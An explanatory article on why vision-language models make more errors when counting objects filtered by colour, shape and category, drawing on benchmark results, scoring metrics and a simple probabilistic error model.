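# Why vision-language models miscount when they must first pick objects by colour, shape and category

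## What does it take to count only the red circles?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. Many papers call it a "multimodal large language model". Counting is one of the simplest tasks to give such a model and one of the more useful. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) lists logistics, safety monitoring and retail analytics as fields where a wrong count has serious consequences.

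Plain counting means counting every object in view, or every object of the only kind present. Filtered counting means counting only the objects that match a description, such as the red thumb pins on a board that also holds pins of other colours. Vision-language models make many more mistakes on filtered questions, and researchers often attribute this to a failure to join each object's colour, shape and category correctly. Judging that explanation requires knowing how a model processes an image and what the published scores measure.

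The example throughout is a white square image, 448 pixels on a side, with 20 shapes scattered over it: 5 red circles, 6 red squares and 9 blue circles, each about 40 pixels across. The question is how many red circles there are. The five red circles are the targets, and the other fifteen shapes are distractors.

### From pixels to a number

The picture enters the model as a grid of pixels, with nothing to mark where one shape stops and the next begins. The model first cuts it into small square patches. In the open model that Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes, each patch measures 14 by 14 pixels, so the picture yields 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 in all. The model's image encoder, a 50-layer network, turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of the others. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that the standard design also adds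 a code for each patch's position.

Muse Glimmer then merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches and projects the result into the format that its language model uses for words. This leaves 256 visual tokens, each covering a cell of 28 by 28 pixels. A red circle 40 pixels wide spreads over two or three cells in each direction, so no single token represents the whole circle. Between four and nine tokens carry pieces of it, and a token at its edge may also carry a small part of a neighbouring blue circle.

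Other models cut the image differently. MiniCPM-V-4.6 compresses the same 448-pixel image to 64 tokens, according to *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026). Each token then covers 56 by 56 pixels, enough for a whole circle and part of its neighbour. Gemma 3 starts from a larger image of 896 by 896 pixels and averages 4,096 patches down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A few newer models have no separate image encoder. Gemma 4 12B Unified, the starting point for *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), feeds merged patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model after a simple projection.

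From there on the process is ordinary text generation. The model puts the visual tokens and the question's tokens in one sequence and generates its reply one token at a time, each conditioned on the image, the question and the reply so far; *LRCP* (2026) describes this as the common architecture. The "5" in the answer is text that the network rates as a likely continuation. By contrast, some specialised counting systems predict a map of object density and add it up, while others draw a box around each object and count the boxes. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (Owusu and Sheshappanavar, 2026) points out that a model that goes directly to text can give a fluent and correct number without locating the objects.

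### Plain and filtered counting, formally

The cleanest definitions come from Rong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *UNICBench*, a benchmark for counting in images, text and audio. Let E be the set of things in question. The plain count is

y = |E|,

where the bars mean "the number of members of". The filtered count is

y = |{e in E : P(e)}|,

the number of members e for which the condition P holds. In the example E has 20 members, P(e) is "e is red and e is a circle", and y is 5. P can join any number of properties, and "red thumb pin" joins a colour to a category. The same picture has other correct counts for other conditions: 11 red objects, 14 circles.

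The task is demanding because of the "and" in P. Suppose a model has correctly counted 20 objects in a picture, of which 11 are red and 14 are circles. The number of red circles could still be anything from 5 to 11, because each extra red circle can be offset by one fewer red square, one fewer blue circle and one more blue square. To get the correct answer, 5, the model must match colour to shape for each object.

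Benchmarks differ on where plain counting ends. *TallyQA* (2018) separated simple questions, which need only object detection ("How many dogs are there?"), from complex ones ("How many dogs are eating?"). Deng and colleagues likewise treat "how many apples" as their basic, unfiltered case, and call a question filtered only when it specifies colour, material, size or a similar attribute. By that convention, "How many circles are there?" would be an unfiltered question about the example picture. Strictly, it is a filtered question with a one-part description, because six squares must be left out of the total. Published scores for basic counting may therefore already include some filtering, and comparing them with the same benchmarks' filtered scores may understate how much filtering hurts performance.

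### Four steps, and what happens when each one fails

Getting from the picture to the answer "5" takes four steps: tell the objects apart, identify each object's features and keep them matched to that object, check whether each object fits the description, then count those that do and state the total. These steps describe the task, and a neural network need not carry them out in this order or as separate operations.

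Individuation means telling one object from the next, whatever their features. It fails when two red circles lie so close that the model merges them into one blob, and the answer drops to 4. It also fails when a circle spans several visual tokens and the model counts it twice, which raises the answer to 6.

A model can get features wrong in two ways. It may misread one. If it registers a red circle as blue, it leaves out a target, which is called a miss, and answers 4. Or it may register every colour and shape correctly but attach one of them to the wrong object. This is usually called a binding error in models, and psychologists call the same mistake in people an illusory conjunction. For example, if a red square lies beside a blue circle and their colours are swapped in the model's internal representation, the representation then contains a blue square and a sixth red circle. The sixth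 circle is a false inclusion, a distractor that gets counted. In this picture, colour swaps can never push the answer below 5, because a swap between a red circle and a blue circle still leaves five red circles, and there are no blue squares for a red circle to swap with. If the picture had a few blue squares, binding errors could lower the count as well as raise it.

A model miscounts when it ignores part of the description while checking each shape. If it ignores "circles", it answers 11, and if it ignores "red", it answers 14. It answers 20 if it ignores both words or reads "red circles" as "red or circular", because every shape in the picture is red or a circle.

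A model can pick out exactly the right five objects and still miscount them. It may skip or repeat one, or the wording of the question may make it more likely to generate a different number.

Some wrong answers point to their cause. An answer of 14 strongly suggests that the model did not use the colour word. An answer of 6 is harder to diagnose, because the model could have counted one circle as two, given a circle the wrong colour, included a red square or made a mistake in the tally. A correct answer can also hide errors. Owusu and Sheshappanavar describe a scene of 10 apples and 3 red tomatoes in which a system finds 7 apples, misses the 3 behind obstructions and counts the 3 tomatoes as apples. It reports 10, so its measured error is zero.

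### The phrase "compositional visual grounding"

In *CountQA*, Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues (2025) described the failure on filtered questions as one of "compositional visual grounding", the ability to filter objects by several properties at once, such as colour, shape and object class, before counting them. Grounding means tying words to the parts of an image they refer to, and a compositional description is one made of several parts. They collected 1,528 counting questions about their own photographs. An appendix discusses individual cases, including white hexagons in a tiled surface and red thumb pins on a board, on which almost all of the 15 models they tested did badly. They suggested that the trouble often starts long before the numerical part of the task.

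That meaning covers more than one of the four steps. The same passage refers to attribute binding, which is part of keeping an object's features together, and to filtering, which is part of testing objects against the description. Tamarapalli and colleagues could not separate the two because they asked the models for only a single integer, which left no record of which pins a model had included. A wrong integer could equally result from merged objects or a bad tally. Their diagnosis is a reasonable reading of the examples, but the examples do not establish it.

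"Compositional" also has other meanings in these papers. Elsewhere in the CountQA paper, a compositional question asks for a sum, such as the total number of sharpies and pens. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "compositional counting" for pictures that contain two or three types of shape, where the model gives a separate number for each. Every shape in its basic test is white with a black outline, so there is no colour to bind. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) tests the skills in separate questions. Some ask for a property of one named object, such as the colour of a car, and others ask how many objects match a phrase such as "glass jars".

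### How researchers score the answers

Suppose a model answers four questions about the example picture and reports one object too many on three of them.

| Question | True count | Answer | Absolute error | Relative error | Mean relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 20 | 21 | 1 | 5% | 0.9 |
| Circles | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Red objects | 11 | 12 | 1 | 9.1% | 0.9 |
| Red circles | 5 | 6 | 1 | 20% | 0.6 |

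Exact match is the share of questions on which the model's count equals the true count, here 25%. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two counts, here 0.75 objects. Relative error divides each distance by the true count before averaging, which gives about 8.5%.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced mean relative accuracy in *Thinking in Space*, for questions about videos of rooms. An answer's score is the share of ten tolerances, from 5% to 50% in steps of five points, that are greater than its relative error. An answer of 6 for a true count of 5 has a relative error of 20%, which is less than six of the tolerances (25, 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50%), so it scores 0.6. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026) also counts a tolerance equal to the error, so the same answer scores 0.7. Relative errors on small counts quite often equal a tolerance exactly, so scores from the two versions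 are not interchangeable.

Absolute error grows with the count because a model can make a mistake on each object. A model that misses each object with a probability of 5% misses one object in 20 on average, and 15 in 300. Real models do worse than that on large counts. In the tests by Rong and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was off by 2.4 on average for true counts up to 10, by 11.4 for counts from 11 to 100, and by 238.4 above 100. Its overall average error of 43.2 mostly reflects the crowded images. *Counting Stacked Objects* (2024), whose scenes contain from 19 to 20,063 objects, therefore reports normalised errors alongside the absolute one.

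When models answer in free text, they can write a number of any size, and one huge answer can distort the average error. The small model InternVL3.5-1B had a mean absolute error of 16,686.6 in the same tests, compared with 4.5 on the low counts. Its mean absolute and mean squared errors over 5,508 questions are together consistent with a single answer of roughly ninety million. Exact match avoids this distortion, but it treats a wrong answer of 6 the same as a wrong answer of ninety million.

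The measures can also rank models differently. On 100 dense synthetic images in HoloCount, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly smaller mean absolute error than Qwen3-VL-32B (32.56 against 32.94). But Qwen came within 5% of the true count on 19% of the images, while Gemini did so on only 6%.

A filter shrinks the true answer, so the choice of measure affects how filtered counting compares with plain counting. In the table, counting one object too many lowers mean relative accuracy by 0.1 on the question about all 20 objects and by 0.4 on the question about the 5 red circles, although the absolute error is 1 in both rows. Exact match instead favours the filtered question, because small counts are easier to get exactly right. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) found that error rose with every increase in the number of objects, most steeply beyond about 30. A fair comparison holds the true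 count fixed, for instance by comparing the mixed picture with one that contains only five red circles.

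## How much do errors rise when the question adds a filter?

Published estimates of how much a filter reduces a model's correct answers range from zero to about half. Much of this range comes from differences in test design. Adding a filter usually changes something else too, such as the number of objects in the picture, the true count or the length of the answer, and each of these can affect accuracy on its own. Four studies come closest to measuring the filter's effect. All four tested models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since outperformed on several counting tests.

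### Everyday photographs

The claim about red thumb pins comes from CountQA, so that is the obvious place to look for a figure on how much a filter raises errors. It has 1,528 questions about 1,001 photographs that Tamarapalli and colleagues took of things such as fruit in a bowl, items on a shelf and cars in a car park. They counted the objects on the spot, where they could look behind a pile or count again, and then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the counts into questions. True counts range from 0 to 400, with a median of 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models, gave the exact number on 42.9% of the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came second with 34.4%, and LLaVA 7B came last with 8.4%.

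Accuracy falls sharply as the count rises. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 60.3% of questions with one to five objects, 44.0% with 6 to 10, 39.3% with 11 to 20 and 27.6% with 21 to 50. Above 50 it was right on 13.9%, though that band appears to contain only 36 questions, judging by its percentages.

The researchers also sorted the photographs by clutter, which is closer to the effect of a filter because a cluttered photograph contains many things that the question does not ask about. Clutter made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.9% on photographs with a clear subject and 42.2% on cluttered ones, while o4-mini scored 32.8% and 35.7%. Both gaps are within the margins of error. Tamarapalli and colleagues point out that the cluttered scenes have smaller counts, 11.5 on average against 15.7. The smaller counts may therefore hide some harm from the surrounding objects.

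The paper does not compare scores on filtered and unfiltered questions. It pools questions about black flower pots and blue umbrellas with questions about eggs and lemons. The researchers labelled the objects, the setting and the clutter, but not whether a question names a colour or some other property. Their statement that error rates are "extremely high" for white hexagons and red thumb pins refers to two photographs in an appendix.

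That appendix lists the models' answers. For the hexagons, the 15 answers run from 6 to 12 and no number occurs more than three times, so at least 12 models were wrong. For the pins, the answers range from 4 to 11. These results are poor but not unusual for this test. On questions with 6 to 10 objects, the exact-match scores of the 15 models average 25%, so only three or four models get a typical question right. In the same appendix, 14 of the 15 models miscounted a pile of 15 jackets, although that question had no filter. The hexagons are also part of a tiled surface, where a model could lose track of neighbouring tiles whatever their colour.

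Comparing average scores on filtered and unfiltered questions could hide the errors a filter adds, because filtered questions have smaller true counts. Suppose a board holds 20 pins, 5 of them red. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 39.3% in the count range that includes 20 and 60.3% in the range that includes 5. If filtering added no errors, the model should score about 21 points higher on the question about red pins than on the question about all the pins. Equal scores would therefore suggest that filtering had lowered accuracy substantially.

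### Pictures with more kinds of shape

Guo and colleagues avoided that problem by drawing their own pictures. Their benchmark, VLMCountBench, uses triangles, squares and circles of one size, placed at random without overlaps on a white 640 by 480 pixel canvas. Pictures have one type of shape at the first level, two at the second and three at the third, and the model reports a separate count for each type. Each type appears between 1 and 20 times in a picture, and each level has 200 questions. The score is the share of types that the model counts exactly.

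| Model | One type | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 54% | 30% |
| GLM-4.5V | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| Ernie 4.5 | 52% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 39% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 33% | 25% |
| Kimi-VL A3B | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 21% | 22% |

Averaged over the eight models, accuracy falls from 45% with one type to 40% with two and 31% with three. The first drop is small. With 200 questions per level, a four-point drop in one model is within sampling error, though all eight models dropped, by four to nine points each. Adding the third type lowered accuracy far more in some models than in others. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 24 points and its average relative error rose from 5% to 13%, while Ernie 4.5 lost five points and Gemma 3 gained one. The widely quoted fall from 58% to 30% is therefore the extreme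 case.

The model has to report counts of the same size at every level, which CountQA does not ensure, and one wrong number does not make the whole answer count as wrong. But the pictures also become more crowded, with an average of 10.5 shapes for one type, 21 for two and 31.5 for three, all on the same canvas. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to distinguish several types in one scene, though crowding alone could produce the same fall.

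The longer answer at the third level is a further complication, because a model must write three numbers in a fixed format and match each to the right name. A model that correctly counts 7 triangles and 15 circles but swaps the numbers scores zero on that picture. The pictures also contain no distractors in the strict sense, because every shape belongs to one of the counts the question asks for.

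Pictures of 30 shapes of one type would help to separate the effect of mixing from that of crowding, but the one-type pictures in VLMCountBench stop at 20 shapes. Thirty triangles are as crowded as ten triangles, ten squares and ten circles, and they require a larger count. If a model does better on the thirty triangles than on the mixture, it must be losing accuracy because of the mixture itself or the longer answer it requires.

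Guo and colleagues also gave each shape a random colour in one version and a random size in another, while the questions still asked only about shape. Random colours helped GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V, perhaps because they made neighbouring shapes easier to tell apart, and clearly hurt Ernie 4.5 and Qwen2.5 72B. Random sizes had less effect on most models. The experiment tested whether irrelevant colour disturbs a count, not filtering by colour, and its mixed results give no reason to think that varied colours harm models in general.

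### Questions sorted by what they demand

In UNICBench, Rong and colleagues labelled each question by the operation it requires. Pattern-level questions require plain counting ("How many people are visible?"). Semantic-level questions require either applying a filter, such as counting only people in red shirts, or counting unique items. Reasoning-level questions require applying an explicit rule, such as counting the folders in a screenshot that were modified in 2022. They put 5,508 questions about images to 21 models and told each to reply with only a number.

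Judging by average error alone, filtering seems to make the models count much less accurately. GPT-4o was off by an average of 41.7 objects on pattern questions and 73.7 on semantic ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was about four times as high on semantic questions, at 291.1 compared with 71.1. The average error was larger on semantic questions for 19 of the 21 models.

The average errors are hard to accept as a measure of how difficult each operation is. All 21 models had their smallest errors on the reasoning questions, including 5.4 for GPT-4o and 4.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would mean that applying a rule about dates is far easier than simply counting people. Rong and colleagues give the likely explanation that the reasoning questions often have small true counts.

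Differences in count could explain the semantic figures too. GPT-4o's average error is 238.4 above 100 objects and at most 11.4 otherwise, so its pattern score would follow if about 15% of the pattern questions had counts above 100, and its semantic score would follow if about 29% of the semantic questions did. The published gap could therefore appear even if the filter added no error. This is only a possibility, since the published averages do not give the distribution of counts at each level. But crowds do appear among the semantic questions. One example asks how many real people are directly visible in a crowd photograph, and one of the models answered 37 when the true number was 22. That question does not mention colour or shape, so the semantic level covers more than the kind of filtering that the red thumb pins require.

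Results on the benchmark's text questions support the same conclusion. GPT-4o's average error on these questions was 26.1 at the pattern level, 9.8 at the semantic level and 122.1 at the reasoning level, so semantic questions were the easiest. The levels are defined the same way for text and images, but the order of difficulty differs.

The paper's main text puts semantic questions at 10.0% of the image set, or about 550, but the supplement puts them at 0.5%, or about 28. The published scores match the main text's figure. GPT-4o's overall error of 43.2 equals the weighted average of its errors at the three levels if semantic questions make up 10% of the total, whereas the supplement's shares would give 41.7. The semantic averages are therefore based on a reasonable number of questions, although a few enormous answers can still dominate them. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-30B had an average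 semantic error of 13,354.7.

Exact match is less sensitive to such answers and to the largest crowds, but the main results include it only for all image questions together. GPT-4o scored 16.6% and the best model, InternVL3.5-241B, scored 21.9%. GPT-5 scored 16.8%, which may understate its ability because Rong and colleagues ran it at its minimum reasoning effort.

### The same picture with a longer question

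*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* isolates the effect of the question by keeping the picture the same and changing only what is asked. The basic picture is a white square, 512 pixels on a side, with up to 50 black circles that do not overlap. Other versions keep the circles' positions and change one property, such as the colour, shape or texture of the objects, or the colour or texture of the background. Each picture comes with a series of increasingly specific questions. The first asks for the number of distinct objects, and later ones name a colour, then a colour and a shape, or a texture, or all of these.

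They tested four open models. The table gives the share of exact answers, calculated from the published baselines and changes.

| Pictures | Properties named in the question | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 9B | Kimi-VL A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | None | 24.0% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| Coloured objects | Colour, shape | 19.7% | 21.4% | 18.9% | 24.6% |
| Textured objects | None | 24.0% | 17.2% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
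| Textured objects | Texture | 15.2% | 9.4% | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| Textured objects | Texture, colour, shape | 13.2% | 9.6% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| Textured background | None | 18.2% | 9.0% | 21.3% | 16.9% |
| Textured background | Colour, shape | 16.4% | 16.8% | 19.3% | 24.5% |

Naming a colour and a shape in the question had almost no effect on average. On the pictures with coloured objects, the four models lost an average of 0.6 points, with two doing worse, one better and one unchanged. On another set that varied the objects' shape, all four gained, by an average of 2.0 points. The number of objects mattered much more. On the coloured objects, Qwen2.5-VL 7B had an average relative error of 8% on pictures with fewer than ten objects and 40% on those with 40 to 50.

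By contrast, when the question named the texture, colour and shape of textured objects, the models lost 7.6 points on average, about a third of their correct answers. The researchers argue that the difficulty comes from the property that is hardest to pick out, not from combining properties in itself. Their results give this some support, because naming the texture alone lowered accuracy as much as the full description did in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and more in InternVL3.

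Part of the loss may come from awkward wording. For dotted objects, one template produces a request to count "dots pattern with blue-green color objects", which a model could easily read as asking for the number of dots. But the simpler question about objects with a given pattern also lowered accuracy, so wording cannot be the whole explanation. Whether errors rise also depends on the measure. When the question named the texture, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's exact match fell from 17.2% to 9.4%, but its average relative error also fell, from 54% to 28%.

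On textured backgrounds, a longer question reduced errors more often than it raised them. A background of bubbles or dots contains shapes that a model can mistake for objects, and the shorter question doesn't specify which ones to count. Asking for white circles raised Kimi-VL's exact match from 16.9% to 24.5% and cut its relative error from 45% to 11%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B improved by a similar amount, while the other two models lost about two points of exact match. This is the only part of the study in which the description rules anything out, but telling white circles from a patterned background is much easier than telling red circles from red squares.

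Unlike the other three studies, these experiments separate the wording from the picture and the true count. But they don't test filtering, because the objects within each picture appear to be alike. If a picture contains only blue circles, "blue circles" describes every object in it. In the notation of the formal definition, the condition P holds for every member of E, so the filtered count equals the plain count. A model could ignore the description and still count correctly. There are no distractors to include by mistake, and a binding error that swaps the colours of two blue circles doesn't change the count.

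The result shows that naming a colour and a shape in the question does little harm to counting when every object matches. If the same models do much worse at counting "red circles" in a picture that also contains red squares and blue circles, the longer question is unlikely to be the reason, and the other objects are the most likely cause.

### Scores in late 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 count much better than the ones in these studies. On Tamarapalli and colleagues' questions, the score tracker LLM Stats lists Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus at 77.0% correct, against 42.9% for the best model in the original paper. CountBench, an older counting test, leaves little room for improvement, since the six models listed on LLM Stats average 97.0% and the best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, reaches 97.8%.

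The *Object Counting Benchmark* from the computer-vision company Roboflow, updated on 19 November 2026, includes the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% at high reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 90.1%, both at low effort, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 88.3%. Each figure is the mean of three runs. Scores from individual runs differ in steps of about 1.35 points, which fits a test of 74 questions, so the half-point gap between the top two models is less than one question.

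Models have improved more slowly at counting objects in crowded photographs. *Give the Model a Finger* (October 2026) reported how often models gave the exact count on three kinds of image, under several test conditions. On arrays of dots, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the condition, and Claude Sonnet 5 58% to 80%. On PixMo-Count, a set of photographs with few objects, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 74% to 82% of the time. On FSC-147, whose photographs often show dozens of similar objects, it was right 21% to 25% of the time and was off by five to eight objects on average. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, was right 12% to 16% of the time on FSC-147. Neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5 mini is among the strongest models now available, and Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 may do considerably better.

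Not every new release has been an improvement. *Count Anything at Any Granularity* (May 2026) reported an average error of 5.5 objects for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.8 for GPT-5. The later GPT-5.2 was off by 9.4 on average, the same as GPT-4o from 2024.

The gains make the older absolute scores a poor guide to current models, but they don't show whether the extra errors caused by filtering have changed. An average such as 77.0% on CountQA combines filtered questions, such as those about red pins, with plain ones, such as those about eggs. Better image encoders and longer reasoning could have improved both kinds equally, or most of the gain could have come from plain questions, leaving filtered ones as a growing share of the remaining errors.

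## Why do similar objects nearby spoil the count?

Each distractor in a picture is one more object that a model can count by mistake. In a picture of only five red circles, the main risk is missing one. If the picture also contains fifteen other objects, some red squares and some blue circles, the model must reject every one of those too, and even a small chance of failing on each adds up.

### How small errors add up

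The following calculation is an illustration with invented error rates. A picture has T targets and D distractors. The model misses each target with probability m, includes each distractor with probability f, and makes each of these mistakes independently of the others. Its count is right only when the number of misses equals the number of false inclusions, and its average error is

D·f − T·m.

Suppose the model misses 5% of targets and wrongly includes 5% of distractors in the example picture, where T = 5 and D = 15. It finds all five targets 77% of the time (0.95⁵), which would also be its exact-match score if there were no distractors. But it rejects all fifteen distractors only 46% of the time, so it makes no mistakes on the whole picture only 36% of the time. In another 8% of cases, misses and false inclusions cancel and the count is right by luck, which brings the exact-match score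 to about 44%. The distractors therefore lower the score from 77% to 44%, even though the model's error rates per object are the same. With 48 distractors, the score would drop to 12%.

The average count in the example is half an object too high (15 × 0.05 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.5). The next table keeps both rates at 5% and the total at 20 shapes, and varies only the number of targets.

| Targets | Distractors | Average error | Exact match |
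|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | +1.0 | 36% |
| 5 | 15 | +0.5 | 44% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 46% |
| 15 | 5 | −0.5 | 44% |
| 20 | 0 | −1.0 | 36% |

The model overcounts when targets are few and undercounts when they are many. The average error is zero when T = D·f/m, where T and D are the numbers of targets and distractors, f is the chance of counting a distractor, and m is the chance of missing a target. A model that misses targets more readily than it counts distractors therefore starts to undercount at a smaller number of targets. Even when the average error is zero, individual counts can be wrong. With ten targets and ten distractors, the model miscounts more than half the time.

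The formula is the same whether the model counts a distractor because it misread a colour, made a binding error or ignored half of the description. In real pictures, f varies from one distractor to the next. When the question is about red circles, for example, a blue square should be easier to reject than a red one.

### Scenes with dozens of look-alikes

*What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* introduced MIMO-Bench (multiple instances of multiple object categories), whose crowded scenes make it a good test of this arithmetic. A typical scene is a living room with dozens of potted plants and pillows. The researchers chose photographs with many objects and a good deal of depth from SA-1B, a large image collection from Meta, and added indoor scenes that they generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

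On average, each target shares its picture with 47.7 other objects of the same category, compared with 6.5 in the next most crowded benchmark measured the same way. These figures come from SAM 3, a model that outlines every object of a named category. The outlined objects include some that nobody would confuse with the target, so the figures measure crowding better than they measure similarity.

The 3,802 questions consist of 3,402 multiple-choice questions about one property of one object and 400 counting questions, such as how many transparent utensils with purple lids are between the stove and the kettle. The average description in a question mentions four objects, two or three properties and three relations between objects. Nine annotators wrote the questions, checked one another's, and discarded any whose answer was not clearly visible. Six other people then took the test to provide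 a human baseline.

| | Property, photographs | Property, generated scenes | Counting, photographs | Counting, generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.3% | 85.7% | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low effort) | 46.5% | 71.8% | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (low effort) | 45.5% | 73.0% | 52.5 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 52.8% | 49.8% | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5 (minimal effort) | 32.0% | 28.0% | 45.8 | 43.0 |
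| Qwen3-VL 32B | 47.7% | 47.0% | 38.5 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 42.4% | 36.2% | 34.2 | 47.6 |

The property columns give the share of correct answers, and the counting columns give mean relative accuracy from 0 to 100. Always choosing the most common answer to each type of property question would score 34.3%, so GPT-5 at minimal effort does no better than that. The tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

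In the table, the Gemini 3 models do far better on the generated scenes than on photographs, and no other model shows a gap of that size. The researchers treat this gap as unexplained, since shuffling the answer options and trying other sets of options moved the scores by at most three points. The counting scores are also imprecise because the 400 questions share a smaller number of pictures. After the researchers accounted for this, the 95% intervals for counting over both kinds of picture were 50.3 to 71.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38.2 to 57.2 for Qwen3-VL 32B. These intervals leave the order of the models uncertain but do not cast doubt on the gap between models and people.

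Models failed on some properties much more often than others. For pillows, they got the type wrong 26.2% of the time and the shape 32.1%, but the pattern 75.3% and the colour 78.0%. For bags, they got the type wrong 35.1% of the time and the pattern 79.2%. Across clothing, bags and pillows, they failed on pattern 70.9% of the time. They did better on the material of plant pots, failing 42.6% of the time. Overall, they failed on fine details such as colour, pattern and material 65.5% of the time, against 55.7% for coarse questions about what an object is or whether it has a certain part.

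A 78% failure rate on pillow colour means the models are right 22% of the time, not far above the 15.8% that random choice would get right on the average question. The models can probably recognise colours but often report the colour of the wrong pillow. This mistake does little harm on questions about type, because neighbouring pillows tend to be of the same type, but it leads to wrong answers about colour.

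Other results support the view that colour is not a hard property in itself. Nguyen, Huang and Hoai (2025), in *Can Current AI Models Count What We Mean, Not What They See?*, photographed 681 scenes, each with two kinds of object. Many of the pairs were closely related, such as black and white peppercorns or long and short chillies. On these pairs, every specialised counting and detection system they tested had a smaller relative error when the two kinds differed in colour than when they differed in size.

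### Too many when targets are few, too few when they are many

MIMO-Bench pooled the counting answers of all the models it tested and sorted them by the true count. The last column of the next table shows the average error that the formula gives for 48 distractors, a false-inclusion rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 5%. The 2.3% rate was chosen so that the formula matches the first row.

| True count | Average error | Exact match | Average error from the formula |
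|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.08 | 33% | +1.08 |
| 1 | +0.74 | 41% | +1.03 |
| 2 | +0.49 | 36% | +0.98 |
| 3 | +0.59 | 35% | +0.93 |
| 4 | −0.54 | 26% | +0.88 |
| 5 | −0.62 | 29% | +0.83 |
| 7 | −2.28 | 3% | +0.73 |
| 10 | −3.12 | 8% | +0.58 |
| 12 | −3.89 | 13% | +0.48 |
| 14 | −9.56 | 0% | +0.38 |

Models overcount when there are three targets or fewer and undercount when there are four or more, as expected from the arithmetic. Even a small error rate can spoil the count in a crowded scene. In the first row, a model that correctly rejects each of 48 distractors about 98% of the time still counts one extra object on average, and it gives the right answer, zero, only a third of the time.

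The rows for the lowest and highest counts are based on little data. The published percentages for a true count of 14 are consistent with as few as 18 answers, which could be one question put to 18 models, and those for a true count of zero are consistent with as few as 36. The researchers call the results above 12 unstable. The change of sign doesn't depend on these rows, because it is clear between 1 and 12.

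Habitual guessing could also help explain why the models overcount when there are few targets and undercount when there are many. A model that always answered "4" would overcount below four and undercount above it. The models' average answer did rise with the number of targets, from 1.7 for one to 4.4 for five and 8.1 for twelve. But it rose by only about half an object for each extra target, which is consistent with a mixture of real counting and habitual guessing.

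The size of the undercount is even harder to explain by small independent errors. With a miss rate of 5%, a model would miss an average of 0.6 targets out of twelve, and it would miss four or more only about once in 450 answers. The actual answers fell short by 3.9 on average. For the switch from overcounting to undercounting to fall between three and four targets, as in the data, the model would have to miss about 30% of them. It would then fall short by only about 2.5 at twelve targets. Even large independent errors cannot account for the undercount unless the miss rate rises with the number of targets.

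A single mistake may remove several targets from the count, such as when a model merges neighbouring objects or overlooks a whole shelf. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, suggest that objects close together may merge because they fall into the same image patch.

MIMO-Bench offers a partial check, because many of its counting questions come in related groups. For example, one question asks for all the throw pillows in the room, and others ask for the pillows on each sofa or armchair. For all 25 model versions compared, the answer for the whole room was on average lower than the sum of the answers for its parts. The average shortfall ranged from 0.19 objects for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort to 6.2 for InternVL3 8B. Models would produce this pattern if they missed objects in large sets, but also if they wrongly included objects in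 small ones, since the pillows on the other sofas are distractors in a question about one sofa.

Models may also estimate large numbers instead of counting. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the vision-language models they tested tended to give middling to high numbers such as 36, 63 or 67, whatever the true count. *CountVideoBench* (2026) reviews earlier work that found a similar pattern in CLIP, an older model that matches images to captions, whose predicted counts cluster around a few common values. The error may also arise when the model puts the quantity into words, since *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a model whose image encoder registers large quantities that its language part fails to name.

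These faults occur even without distractors. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NumerosityVLM*, gave seven open models pictures of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures on a white background, with only one category in each picture. The models still underestimated the larger numbers. Part of this comes from the test's format, because the models chose from twelve options that ended at 100, so any wrong answer for 100 objects had to be too low. Still, some of the undercounting in crowded scenes probably comes from counting itself and would remain without distractors.

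How researchers word the question and score the answers can also add to an undercount. The counting prompt in MIMO-Bench limited the count to clearly visible objects when some were ambiguous or heavily hidden, which would lower answers in dense scenes. *VisualOverload* (2025), a test on very dense images, found that many of the errors at high counts were refusals or blanks, such as "too many objects to count", and scored refusals as zero. MIMO-Bench does not have this second problem, since it found no answers in the wrong format.

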